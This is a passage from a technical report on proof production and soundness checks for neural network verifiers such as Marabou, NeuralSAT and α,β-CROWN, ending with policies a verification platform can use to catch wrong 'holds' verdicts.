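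The rules NeuralSAT records during its search could serve as another form of proof. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes it. In the example, it could record "h1 must be on", "if h1 is on, h2 must be on" and "h1 and h2 cannot both be on". These rules cannot all hold, which proves that no counterexample exists. A checker would have to verify both this logic and the bounds behind each rule. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposed extracting such proofs, with little expected overhead. The group has since published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

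### The cost and coverage of proofs

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that producing and checking proofs added only "mild overhead" in a test on the aircraft networks. Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 queries. False properties have counterexamples instead of proofs, so its success rate on true properties is higher than 113 in 180. The 180 queries appear to be the competition's aircraft benchmark without its six single-network instances. In the full benchmark 139 properties hold, so Marabou probably certified at least 81% of the true ones.

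Proof size is a more serious problem. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 each, for networks with only 300 neurons. If each leaf stored 300 multipliers, an average proof would contain nearly four million numbers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

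A better format can't remove this problem entirely. Because verification is NP-complete, a short, quickly checkable proof for every true property would settle a major open question in computer science in a way most experts consider unlikely. Individual proofs can still shrink. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that the same verdict may have several proofs, so a tool can look for a smaller one.

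The checker can also contain errors. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is part of the verifier itself, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It certified more than 99.99% of the leaves in the aircraft test and left the rest to an SMT solver. Rounding matters most when the contradiction is narrow. In single precision, 2.00000001 rounds to 2, so a checker would miss the contradiction in 2.00000001 ≤ 2.

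*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate checker for Marabou's proofs, written in a language that also supports formal proofs about programs, so its developers can prove the checker correct. But a proof about real-number arithmetic doesn't account for rounding when the network runs.

Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, but not for every network it can verify. Proofs from the 2022 version also did not cover preprocessing, which ran before proof production began. Marabou did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

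### Policies for a platform

Every platform should rerun counterexamples on the original network, preferably on the hardware where the network will be used. This takes one run per counterexample. If a counterexample is valid but another verifier returned "holds", the platform should return "violated" and record the conflict. If a counterexample fails the check, the platform should discard it, but the failed check doesn't prove that the property holds.

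A platform can also keep searching for counterexamples after a verifier first reports that a property holds. Spending an extra minute on each of 1,000 true properties adds nearly 17 hours of processor time. The extra search catches only errors that an attack or another verifier can expose, so it would probably miss most of SoundnessBench's hidden counterexamples.

ACT has a check for bugs in the bounds that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values inside the network stay within the verifier's bounds. Suppose a faulty verifier computes an upper bound of 1.5 for h1 in the two-neuron network. The input (1, 0.8) gives h1 = 1.8, which exposes the error even if the final verdict is correct. A platform can run this check only if the verifier outputs its intermediate bounds, which separate programs usually don't.

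Requiring two verifiers to return "holds" gives more protection if their errors are independent. If each is wrong on 1% of false properties, both would then be wrong on only 0.01%. If they share the faulty code, both could still be wrong on 1%. On one of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned "holds" on all nine false properties when splitting neurons, so requiring them to agree would not have caught any of these errors. Pairing α,β-CROWN with PyRAT would be better because PyRAT uses different methods.

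Requiring verifiers to agree also reduces the number of properties a platform can prove. On the 2026 CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 127 instances and PyRAT 88, so a platform that required both could accept at most 88. It would also have to wait for the slower verifier on every instance. A platform could return the 39 or more instances that only one verifier proved as "holds, unconfirmed" and let the user decide whether one verifier is enough.

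Before adding or updating a back-end, developers can run it on SoundnessBench's 206 false properties and the 100 SAT ReLU instances. With a limit of 100 seconds each, this takes at most eight and a half hours. They should add tests for any type of layer that these benchmarks don't cover.

Proof checking gives the strongest protection against bugs in a verifier, but it limits the choice of back-end, and the proof files may be very large. It is most practical for small ReLU networks where a wrong "holds" verdict could cause serious harm, such as aircraft controllers. The checker should read the original network and property files, because a valid proof about a mistranslated problem doesn't establish anything about the network in use.
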